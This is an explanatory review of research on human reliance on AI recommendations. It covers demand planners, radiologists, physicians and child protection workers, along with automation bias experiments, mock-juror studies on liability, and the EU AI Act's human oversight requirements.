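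The lung specialists' method took extra time, even for simple cases. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in doubt, but the AI gave one for every patient. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may pressure radiologists into skipping the checks that make it useful. The tools have improved since 2019, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. As the AI improves, ignoring it is more likely to be a mistake, but radiologists don't gain any time to check it.

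Lebovitz and colleagues don't extend their findings to supply chain logistics, which they cite as a field where errors have minor consequences. That limit is reasonable for one week's forecast of one brand of yogurt. A decision about a scarce medicine or the launch of a flagship product is closer to a medical diagnosis, and a planner can investigate it similarly, by calling the customer or checking the promotion calendar. Planners have time to do this for only a few products, so the company has to choose which ones.

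### Asking a language model about the plan

Microsoft uses optimization software to decide which servers to ship to which data centers and when, and planners check that the result meets the needs of the business. Some of these planners can now investigate a recommendation by asking a language model about it. They used to ask the engineers who had built the software, and could wait days for an answer.

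*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* explains how a language model can help planners find out what an override would cost before they make it. Suppose a planner asks how much more it would cost to install a group of servers a week earlier. The language model translates the question into a small change to the mathematical model behind the plan. The optimization software then calculates a new plan, and the language model reports the difference in cost. The planner needs a much better reason for an override that adds $200,000 than for one that adds $200.

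The assistant has saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spend investigating such plans. Three of the chapter's four authors are at Microsoft, so this estimate comes from people involved in the work. They also chose which enthusiastic comments from planners to quote. An independent comparison of planners with and without the assistant would be stronger evidence.

The 23% saving also applies only to investigation, so a planner who spends ten hours a week on it would save a little over two hours. That seems modest given that answers arrive in minutes instead of days, but planners could probably do other work while they waited for an engineer. So far, the assistant supports only the most common questions.

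The assistant's answers were about 90% accurate with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. At that rate, a planner who asks 20 questions a week would get about two wrong answers. Such errors can be hard to notice. If a planner asks whether the company can use a factory "better", the language model might take this to mean lower costs when the planner meant higher output. The optimization software would then correctly answer the wrong question. The chapter suggests training planners to ask more precise questions or having the assistant ask what they mean. The assistant could also describe the change it is about to make in plain words, so that planners without mathematical training can catch the misunderstanding.

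### More authority and less clear decisions

Generative AI, which produces new content such as text or scenarios, may also change which decisions planners make. Shurrab and Jonsson (2026), in *Augmentation or overwhelm?*, compared job specifications for planning roles at twelve companies. Four (Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and The Warehouse Group) had adopted generative AI or were preparing to, and eight hadn't. They grouped the companies using sources other than the job advertisements, such as executives' statements, so that mentions of AI in the advertisements wouldn't affect the grouping. They also interviewed one manager each at Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and GKN Automotive, a non-adopter.

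Most of the non-adopters wanted planners who would follow procedures, keep accurate records and deal with exceptions, while the adopters wanted people who could redesign the planning process and spot risks early. The Amazon manager said that planners there now make "million-dollar inventory decisions on their own", which once needed senior approval.

Those decisions have also become harder to define. For a big event, an Amazon planner might once have compared three scenarios, whereas AI can now generate 300, each with its own probability. The manager said an analysis that used to take six to eight hours now takes five minutes. But reading 300 scenarios for just one minute each would take five hours, so choosing between them could use up much of the time saved. Amazon's system therefore screens the scenarios and sends people only those that deviate far enough from expectations. Shurrab and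 Jonsson call this combination of wider authority and less clear choices the "autonomy–ambiguity paradox".

At Colgate-Palmolive, planners receive a written explanation of the extra sales that the system predicts from a promotion. This could prevent the double counting that Khosrowabadi and colleagues found at the European grocer.

The evidence for these changes is thin. Amazon would probably look for different planners than a small retailer even without generative AI, and Shurrab and Jonsson had no confirmation that Tesla's planners were using it. The job specifications also lagged behind practice. Those from Amazon and Colgate-Palmolive still emphasized older tools like Excel after AI had changed their planners' work. All four interviewees were managers or directors, and a planner might see the same new authority as more blame for decisions that nobody has time to examine.

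Shurrab and Jonsson warn that planners may have to check the AI's work on top of all their old tasks, which could lead to burnout and resignations. They base this warning on earlier research on work and technology, not on evidence of overload at the companies they studied. The warning is worth testing, because a company that measures only how quickly the AI produces an analysis would miss the time planners spend checking it.

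At the most advanced stage of Shurrab and Jonsson's model, planners manage AI agents that carry out several steps of the work themselves. The company needs rules on what the agents may do alone, when they must ask a person, and how it records human overrides. Shurrab and Jonsson point out that too much oversight removes the speed that made the agents attractive. If agents place 2,000 orders a day and refer 5% of them to a planner who needs three minutes for each, the planner spends five hours a day on reviews. Referring only 1% would reduce this to one hour, but the planner would not see most of the orders referred under the 5% rule. Whether that matters depends on how well the rule picks out bad orders, so the company should also check a random sample of the orders that the agents didn't refer.

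### What people say about their trust

The hospital study shows that a survey of attitudes can be a poor guide to what people do. Lebovitz and colleagues found that all three departments had positive attitudes to AI, with no significant differences between them. The bone age specialists had been especially enthusiastic about their tool before they began using it. Usage data would have been misleading too, because radiologists in every department clicked to display the AI's results. The researchers had to watch them work to see that one department used those results and the other two mostly didn't.

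Trust ratings are hard to interpret because "trust" can mean several things. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, while Chen and colleagues define it as willingness to rely on a system. A planner who gives a system 6 out of 7 for trust may mean that its forecasts are accurate, that the company bought it for good reasons or that they usually follow its recommendations. The logistics experts could truthfully have given their system a high score and overridden its plan for a tired driver the same afternoon.

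People may also be willing to rely on something they don't trust. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a study of 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Giving estimates as a range, for example $18 to $24 an hour instead of $21, increased their trust. More detailed predictions and cautious wording made the drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. A driver who doubts an hourly forecast may still plan around it because they have nothing better. Drivers' stated willingness to rely on the tool may also differ from what they actually do.

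In one of several laboratory experiments in Kahr's thesis, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. Trust and reliance were related but could change at different speeds. Some early experiences had a lasting influence, so people temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed.

A yearly survey of planners' trust would therefore be of little use for predicting how they will treat next month's forecasts, especially if the company updates its software in between. Asking planners about a particular override on the day they make it would be more useful, because they are more likely to remember the reason and the company can later compare it with what happened.

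## Studies of doctors and child protection workers

Medical researchers can test directly whether doctors accept wrong AI recommendations, by showing them a scan for which the researchers know the right diagnosis and a wrong answer that supposedly comes from an AI. Company records show which forecasts planners changed, but not whether a planner looked at a badly wrong forecast and left it unchanged. Doctors and child protection workers also consider cases one at a time, so they have usually looked at a case before accepting a recommendation, while a planner with thousands of forecasts may accept one without looking at it.

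Mistakes are also more serious in medicine and child protection than in planning. A wrong forecast may leave a shop with unsold food, while a missed tumor or an ignored report of abuse can lead to a death. Doctors and caseworkers therefore have a strong reason to check a system's output. But in most of the medical experiments, the patients are fictional or their treatment is long over, so participants may check less carefully than they would at work.

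### Wrong suggestions for mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. For each image, the radiologists chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, such as order a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the following 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher:

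| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying the suggestions. At the rates in the table, they would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced group would get about 71%. The less experienced radiologists therefore followed wrong suggestions too often and right ones not often enough.

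The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a working AI, so the experiment can't show how often a real tool would mislead radiologists. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and might become less watchful with one that was wrong 2% of the time. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment also doesn't show how well they would have read the same images alone. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were unusually difficult, some of the errors would have happened anyway.

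A real tool did much better in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, so AI support did not lead to more missed cancers.

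Automation bias could still have occurred in the Swedish trial, even though AI support raised the share of cancers that screening caught from about 74% to 81%. If, out of 100 cancers, the AI helped radiologists find ten that they would otherwise have missed but led them to dismiss three that they would have found alone, the total found would still rise by seven. A hospital would then have good reason both to use the tool and to find out why radiologists dismissed those three.

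### Experts who take little advice

In a 2025 study by Küper, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with AI advice and answered questionnaires about trust. They relied little on the advice.

It may be reasonable for an expert to rely little on AI. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a comparison in which dermatologists with more than ten years' experience of examining magnified skin images were 74.2% accurate, against 72.2% for the best AI and 56.7% for an older one. An expert who always deferred to the best AI would do slightly worse, and one who always deferred to the older AI would do much worse. But two equally accurate judges can still help each other if they make different mistakes, as the formula for combining forecasts shows, so disagreement with a good AI is at least a reason to look again.

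In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists wore eye-tracking equipment while they diagnosed 16 images. Their eyes stopped on more points when they disagreed with the AI, a sign of greater mental effort. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms than with one that gave no explanation.

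Doctors can also give too little weight to a system that is far more accurate than they are. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older language model. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital that knew only the model's score would have expected a much larger improvement.

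### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Doctors catch some errors much more easily than a wrong mammogram category. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their doses. The researchers made the recommendation unsafe for two of the patients, usually with an extreme dose.

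The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where the physician would only have asked a senior colleague for an opinion. That colleague would probably have stopped the treatment.

These physicians had no time pressure and could recognize an extreme dose from their training. The wrong suggestions shown to the radiologists were other categories on the same short scale, and none would have looked absurd on its own. Similarly, most planners would notice a mistaken forecast of 10,000 umbrellas for a shop that usually sells 100, but they could easily accept one of 130.

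A recommendation can influence people even when they reject it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in physicians' weight on advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were further from the physicians' own, the same weight could move the prescription much further. Doses of the blood pressure drug shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A planner who expects to sell 100 umbrellas might similarly reject a forecast of 1,000 but still enter 150.

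The physicians who moved furthest toward unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Requests for one rose from 40% of cases before physicians saw a recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. Consulting a senior colleague may therefore make up for some lack of experience, provided the colleague is available and hasn't already seen the same AI recommendation.

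The AI's explanations seemed to help less. Physicians looked at the AI's screen about 37% more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They apparently recognized a bad dose by comparing it with what they already knew. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse also tried three times to change the physician's decision about whether to stop the AI. This worked 5% of the time. The two physicians who gave in were both junior, and both switched from stopping an unsafe treatment to allowing it.

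### Recommendations that arrive too late

A team treating a badly injured child may have to decide within minutes whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI support for these decisions with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. Each clinician heard 12 case reports, averaging about a minute and a half, and had 30 seconds after each to finish answering. For some cases, a display summarized the patient's condition as the report went on. For others, it also recommended for or against each treatment at the end, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

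Many clinicians had decided before the AI's recommendation appeared. In about a third of the decisions, they had already moved on to the next patient. Of the clinicians who described how they used the recommendations, 18 considered them and 12 ignored them. Some of those 12 thought the AI missed important nuances, or distrusted it because nobody had told them how it was trained.

Clinicians were still more accurate with the summaries and recommendations than without AI, when about 56% of their answers were correct. With both kinds of support, 64% of the answers they settled on during the report were correct, as were 68% of those they settled on afterwards. The recommendations seem to explain only part of this improvement. In 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times after seeing it, although others waited for the recommendation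 before answering. In 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they switched from the right answer to a wrong one only twice.

The running summary may account for some of the benefit, by helping clinicians keep track of what they heard. But Mastrianni and colleagues found no clear improvement from the summary alone, and no clear difference between the summary alone and the summary with recommendations. The experiment supports giving emergency teams the summary and recommendations together, but doesn't show which part they need.

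### Citations that support a wrong answer

Language models can now cite medical sources for their answers, which should make the answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an assistant that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Before giving their final answer, the physicians judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

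What they did when they disagreed with the assistant depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's behavior | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the assistant's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the assistant's was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

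Chanda and colleagues warn that apparent support for a wrong answer can lead physicians to abandon a right one. The warning is justified, but the same figures show that physicians relied on the assistant too little overall. In the table's 219 disagreements where either the physician or the assistant was right, physicians chose the right answer 141 times, whereas always switching to the assistant's answer would have been right 171 times. Even when no source seemed to support the assistant, always switching would have been right 50 times, while physicians were right 40 times.

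The physicians didn't know how accurate the assistant was, so they could not have known that always switching was a good policy. Switching every time would also be a poor policy wherever a wrong switch does much more harm than a missed correction. The citations may not have caused the physicians' choices. A plausible wrong answer could convince a physician directly and also make a vaguely related source look like support for it. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to show the same wrong answer with and without the misleading source.

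Doctors trained to be critical of AI may still follow its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Telling people after each case whether the AI was right doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, with diagnoses and advice from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every case and gained or lost points, but still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected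 about 16% of the right ones.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Their doubts may have been too vague to act on. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses, and feedback on one patient's illness is little help in judging the advice for the next patient. The feedback could only make them more suspicious in general, and in one of the two sets of cases their trust didn't decline at all.

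### A risk score for reports of child abuse

Child protection provides the strongest evidence that a system can help professionals who don't simply follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to review reports of possible abuse or neglect. The teams send an investigator to about 30% of the families. Most of the others never hear from the agency and may not know that anyone reported them.

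An algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It mainly used the family's past contact with child protection services, and did not use the new report. Social workers could have looked up nearly all of this history themselves. They knew what information the algorithm used, and had been warned in training against deciding by the score alone. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

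For 17 months, the county showed the scores for a random selection of families and hid them for the rest. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The experiment covered 4,681 children, and Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to follow the 3,431 reported in the first year. Children whose scores the teams could see had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

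When the teams could see the scores, they did not investigate more families, or even more of the children with high scores. A researcher who measured reliance by checking whether decisions moved toward the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

Teams chose better among children with similar scores when they could see the scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams could not see the scores. Suppose a team can visit 30 of 100 families, and ten of the 100 children are in serious danger. If the team used to reach four of those ten and now reaches six, it protects two more children with the same number of visits.

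The score seems to have helped by freeing the teams to think about other things. Their meeting notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, which the score for a single child doesn't make clear. The notes also more often contained words like "new", "prior" and "immediate", which suggests that the teams were comparing the latest report with the family's past. Both increases were only about 4 percentage points, and the first could be due to chance. The score helped mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

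Grimon and Mills describe the team's judgment with a simple model. The team forms an impression, m, of a child's true risk, r, but the impression contains random error, ε. The best estimate of the risk lies between the impression and the average risk of all children, α:

Estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(ε))

If the average risk is 10 and the variances of true risk and of the error are both 4, then γ is 0.5, and a team whose impression of a child is 14 should estimate the risk at 12. If a clear summary of the family's history reduces the error variance to 1, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 13.2. In this model, a good algorithm lets people rely more on their own impression because it makes that impression more reliable.

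In the model, a score could also reduce unfair treatment, because a team with a vague impression of a child falls back on its beliefs about the average, which may be wrong for some groups. In the experiment, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children without the scores, but at similar rates with them. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

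The county couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, because the law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, the teams with access to the scores did at least as well, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth, probably for little benefit, since the teams were already good at recognizing which of those children were safe.

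For planners, the equivalent would be a forecast that reliably summarizes a product's sales history, so that they can spend their time on the street festival or the customer's phone call. Grimon and Mills compare the social workers with store managers who moved automated orders to quieter days. The comparison is limited because the algorithm in Colorado left out the new report, so the teams had private information about every child, while planners have none about most of their products. Encouraging planners to look for complementary information everywhere might lead to more adjustments based on noise.

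### Experience, time, feedback and ease of checking

Experience helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions without making them worse at using right ones. Its effects may be more mixed among planners. A radiologist's knowledge of what a tumor looks like still applies when the hospital installs new software. An experienced planner knows the customers and the software's usual mistakes, but may also have habits from an older system that lead to double counting.

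Relying on AI may also erode the skills people need to override it. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel. After they had used it routinely, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI may explain the drop. A planner who has accepted nearly every forecast for years might have similar trouble when the system fails.

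Time pressure can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. But the trauma clinicians were in a hurry and often ignored the AI. Two earlier experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues describe suggest an explanation. When people saw an AI's prediction at the start, those with less time stayed closer to it, even when it was wrong. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation, those with less time stayed closer to their own decision.

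People under time pressure therefore seem to rely more on whichever estimate comes first, their own or the software's. Planners normally see the software's forecast first, so a heavy workload should make them accept more of its numbers, as the small share of changed forecasts at large retailers suggests. A company could ask planners for their own estimate first, but this would take time and might make them stick to that estimate. Doing this makes most sense for a few important products.

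Planners get better feedback than the other professions because they see sales figures within weeks. A radiologist may wait years to learn that a patient had cancer, and a social worker may never learn whether a child would have been safe without an investigation. Yet planners at the multinational drug company repeated large mistakes from one month to the next, and the nurses accepted half of the wrong advice despite immediate feedback. Feedback probably helps only when people can connect an error to something they could have noticed beforehand. For example, telling a planner "you added 40 units for a discount that the forecast already included" is more useful than saying "the forecast was 40 units too high".

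Much of the difference between the medical studies comes from how easily doctors could check the AI's recommendations. Physicians caught extreme doses because they knew the normal range, while radiologists could check a recommendation only against the same ambiguous image. Physicians who were given cited sources could check those, but sometimes misjudged them. Planners are in the radiologists' position with most ordinary products because they can check a recommendation only against the sales history.

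### Why one field worries about obedience and the other about interference

Researchers who study doctors more often warn of over-reliance, while those who study planners more often warn of harmful overrides. Much of this contrast probably comes from how researchers look for mistakes. Suppose a planner reviews 100 forecasts, of which 20 are badly wrong. The planner improves five of the bad ones, makes five good ones worse and leaves the rest alone. Researchers using company records would examine the ten changes and report that half of the overrides did harm. Researchers running an experiment with planted errors would report that the planner accepted 15 of the 20 bad forecasts, which looks like severe automation bias.

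Medical researchers can count how often doctors accept wrong AI recommendations because many of their cases have a known right answer. In demand planning, almost every forecast is somewhat wrong, so researchers have no obvious way to decide which errors a planner should have caught. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis. Most measured short-term performance on a task, such as accuracy, instead of what happened to patients.

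Planners' work also differs from doctors' work. A planner can change a forecast from 100 to 104 just to show that they have reviewed it, but a radiologist who has to choose a category can't make a token adjustment. Sales and finance departments press planners to change the numbers, whereas participants in a medical experiment have no budget to defend. Planners also see the software's errors every week, which makes algorithm aversion more likely.

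These findings don't show that doctors are inherently more likely than planners to follow AI recommendations. Two of the three hospital departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed mostly ignored their AI, and the physicians in the GPT-4 trial gained little from using a model that performed far better than they did. Planners at companies with very large product ranges leave most forecasts unchanged, including some that must be badly wrong.

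A company could use the method from the medical studies to find out how many errors its planners miss. Each month, it could put a few deliberately wrong forecasts on planners' screens, such as one that leaves out a known promotion, and restore the correct numbers before the software places any orders. Planners would need to know about the tests in advance, because discovering one unexpectedly could damage their trust in every other forecast.

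## Law, liability and experiments on blame

A planner who is made answerable for a forecast may choose the number that is easiest to defend, although companies usually hope that this responsibility will lead to more careful checking. If managers blame planners more for failed overrides than for failed recommendations they accepted, the easiest number to defend is the system's own.

### Having to justify a decision

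In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA measured automation bias with a simple flight simulation. Skitka's *Automation* describes a version in which 80 students had to follow a moving target, watch a map and respond when gauges entered a danger zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it about four times. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

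In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces such errors, varying what students had to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), accountability also improved their performance on the task as a whole. Planners might respond similarly if they had to explain how accurate their forecasts were, but planners accountable only for meeting deadlines have a reason to check less.

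The effect was harder to produce in professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with airline pilots, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter may be unable to make them feel much more accountable. The feeling itself may not prevent errors either, since careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

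Few researchers have repeated these tests. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only among those who were not held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a game where they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their individual scores, but not clearly in the combined score of player and partner. People who think nobody is recording a game may not try very hard, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of accountability.

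Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A planner who has attended the same review meeting every month for six years may not stay as alert as a student who expects one interview after an hour's work.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and don't know what their audience thinks. Planners usually do know. A planner who has to defend a forecast to a sales director who wants a high number can avoid trouble by entering one. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can make managers' decisions worse. A company might get better results by having planners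 explain a few forecasts, before the sales figures arrive, to someone with no stake in the number.

### What mock jurors punish

If a patient sues a doctor, jurors may decide whether the doctor acted reasonably, and by then they may know whether the AI's recommendation was right.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it.

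Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. They didn't give a verdict, so the study can't show how many would have found the doctor liable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, not on juries. These were the average ratings:

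| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected correct advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Followed wrong advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected correct advice and gave the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

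In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it, and the difference was the same for the high dose. They therefore judged the same treatment, with the same bad result, more harshly when the doctor had overridden a correct system than when the doctor had followed a wrong one.

The pattern was weaker when Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment. Among Americans, both differences shrank to 0.42 points. German adults rated the high dose almost the same whether or not the AI had recommended it, and the difference in German physicians' ratings of the standard dose could be due to chance. Americans may have become more aware that AI makes mistakes, though the two studies also worded the question slightly differently. All but one of the average ratings in the table are above 4, the midpoint of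 the scale, so most groups leaned toward calling the decision reasonable even when the doctor had rejected correct advice.

These ratings measure blame after a patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor should also consider how likely the harm is. Suppose following the AI would harm 10% of patients like this one and overriding it would harm 5%. If juries would find against the doctor in 40% of the cases where following caused harm and 60% of those where overriding did, the doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit is 4% for following and 3% for overriding. A doctor with strong evidence against a recommendation can therefore be legally safer rejecting it, even though juries would judge the doctor more harshly if the patient were harmed.

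Bernstein and colleagues asked for verdicts in a randomized study with more than 1,300 participants, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late. Participants read a version with no AI, or one in which an AI had either found the problem or missed it too. Some also learned the AI's error rates. These were the results for the brain bleed:

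| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, agreeing with a wrong AI protected the radiologist only slightly, while disagreeing with a correct AI did much more damage. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Learning that AI also misses bleeds seems to have made them more forgiving of a person who missed one.

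A radiologist sued for rejecting an AI's warning needs jurors to know a different error rate, the share of the AI's warnings that are false. If an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a bleed, that rate is 90%. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false warnings and finds nine of the ten bleeds has done well, but a lawsuit would be about the one they missed.

The radiologist's procedure also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. The radiologist who looked twice had missed the bleed both times,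 so participants were apparently judging effort more than accuracy. A hospital could require two readings to reduce its legal risk, but it would have to pay for the extra time even if the second reading caught no more bleeds.

None of these experiments included a radiologist who accepted a false warning. That mistake typically leads to more tests for a healthy patient and is less likely to end in court than a missed bleed. Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then face anxiety and discomfort from unnecessary follow-up, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

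Jurors in real trials hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other, while participants in these experiments read a short description alone. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, although the settlement amount depends partly on what the lawyers expect a jury to do.

Courts have had little opportunity to settle the question. Sánchez reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Clinicians' worries about ignoring AI therefore have some basis. Sánchez supports the advice that doctors should record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than the fact that the system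 produced it. A similar note would help a planner explain a forecast to a manager who asks about it three months later.

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that if AI tools become a normal part of good care, the legal standard could change, and a doctor could be negligent for not using one. That would make overriding a tool riskier, unless courts also accept that using it properly includes sometimes rejecting its advice.

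### What European law requires

Malpractice law assigns blame after harm, whereas the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to ensure in advance that somebody can intervene. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

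Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires that systems be supplied in a way that lets users remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, especially when the systems give recommendations for human decisions. Awareness is weak protection against a bias, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice in the trial that Sánchez describes. Article 26 may matter more in practice. It requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

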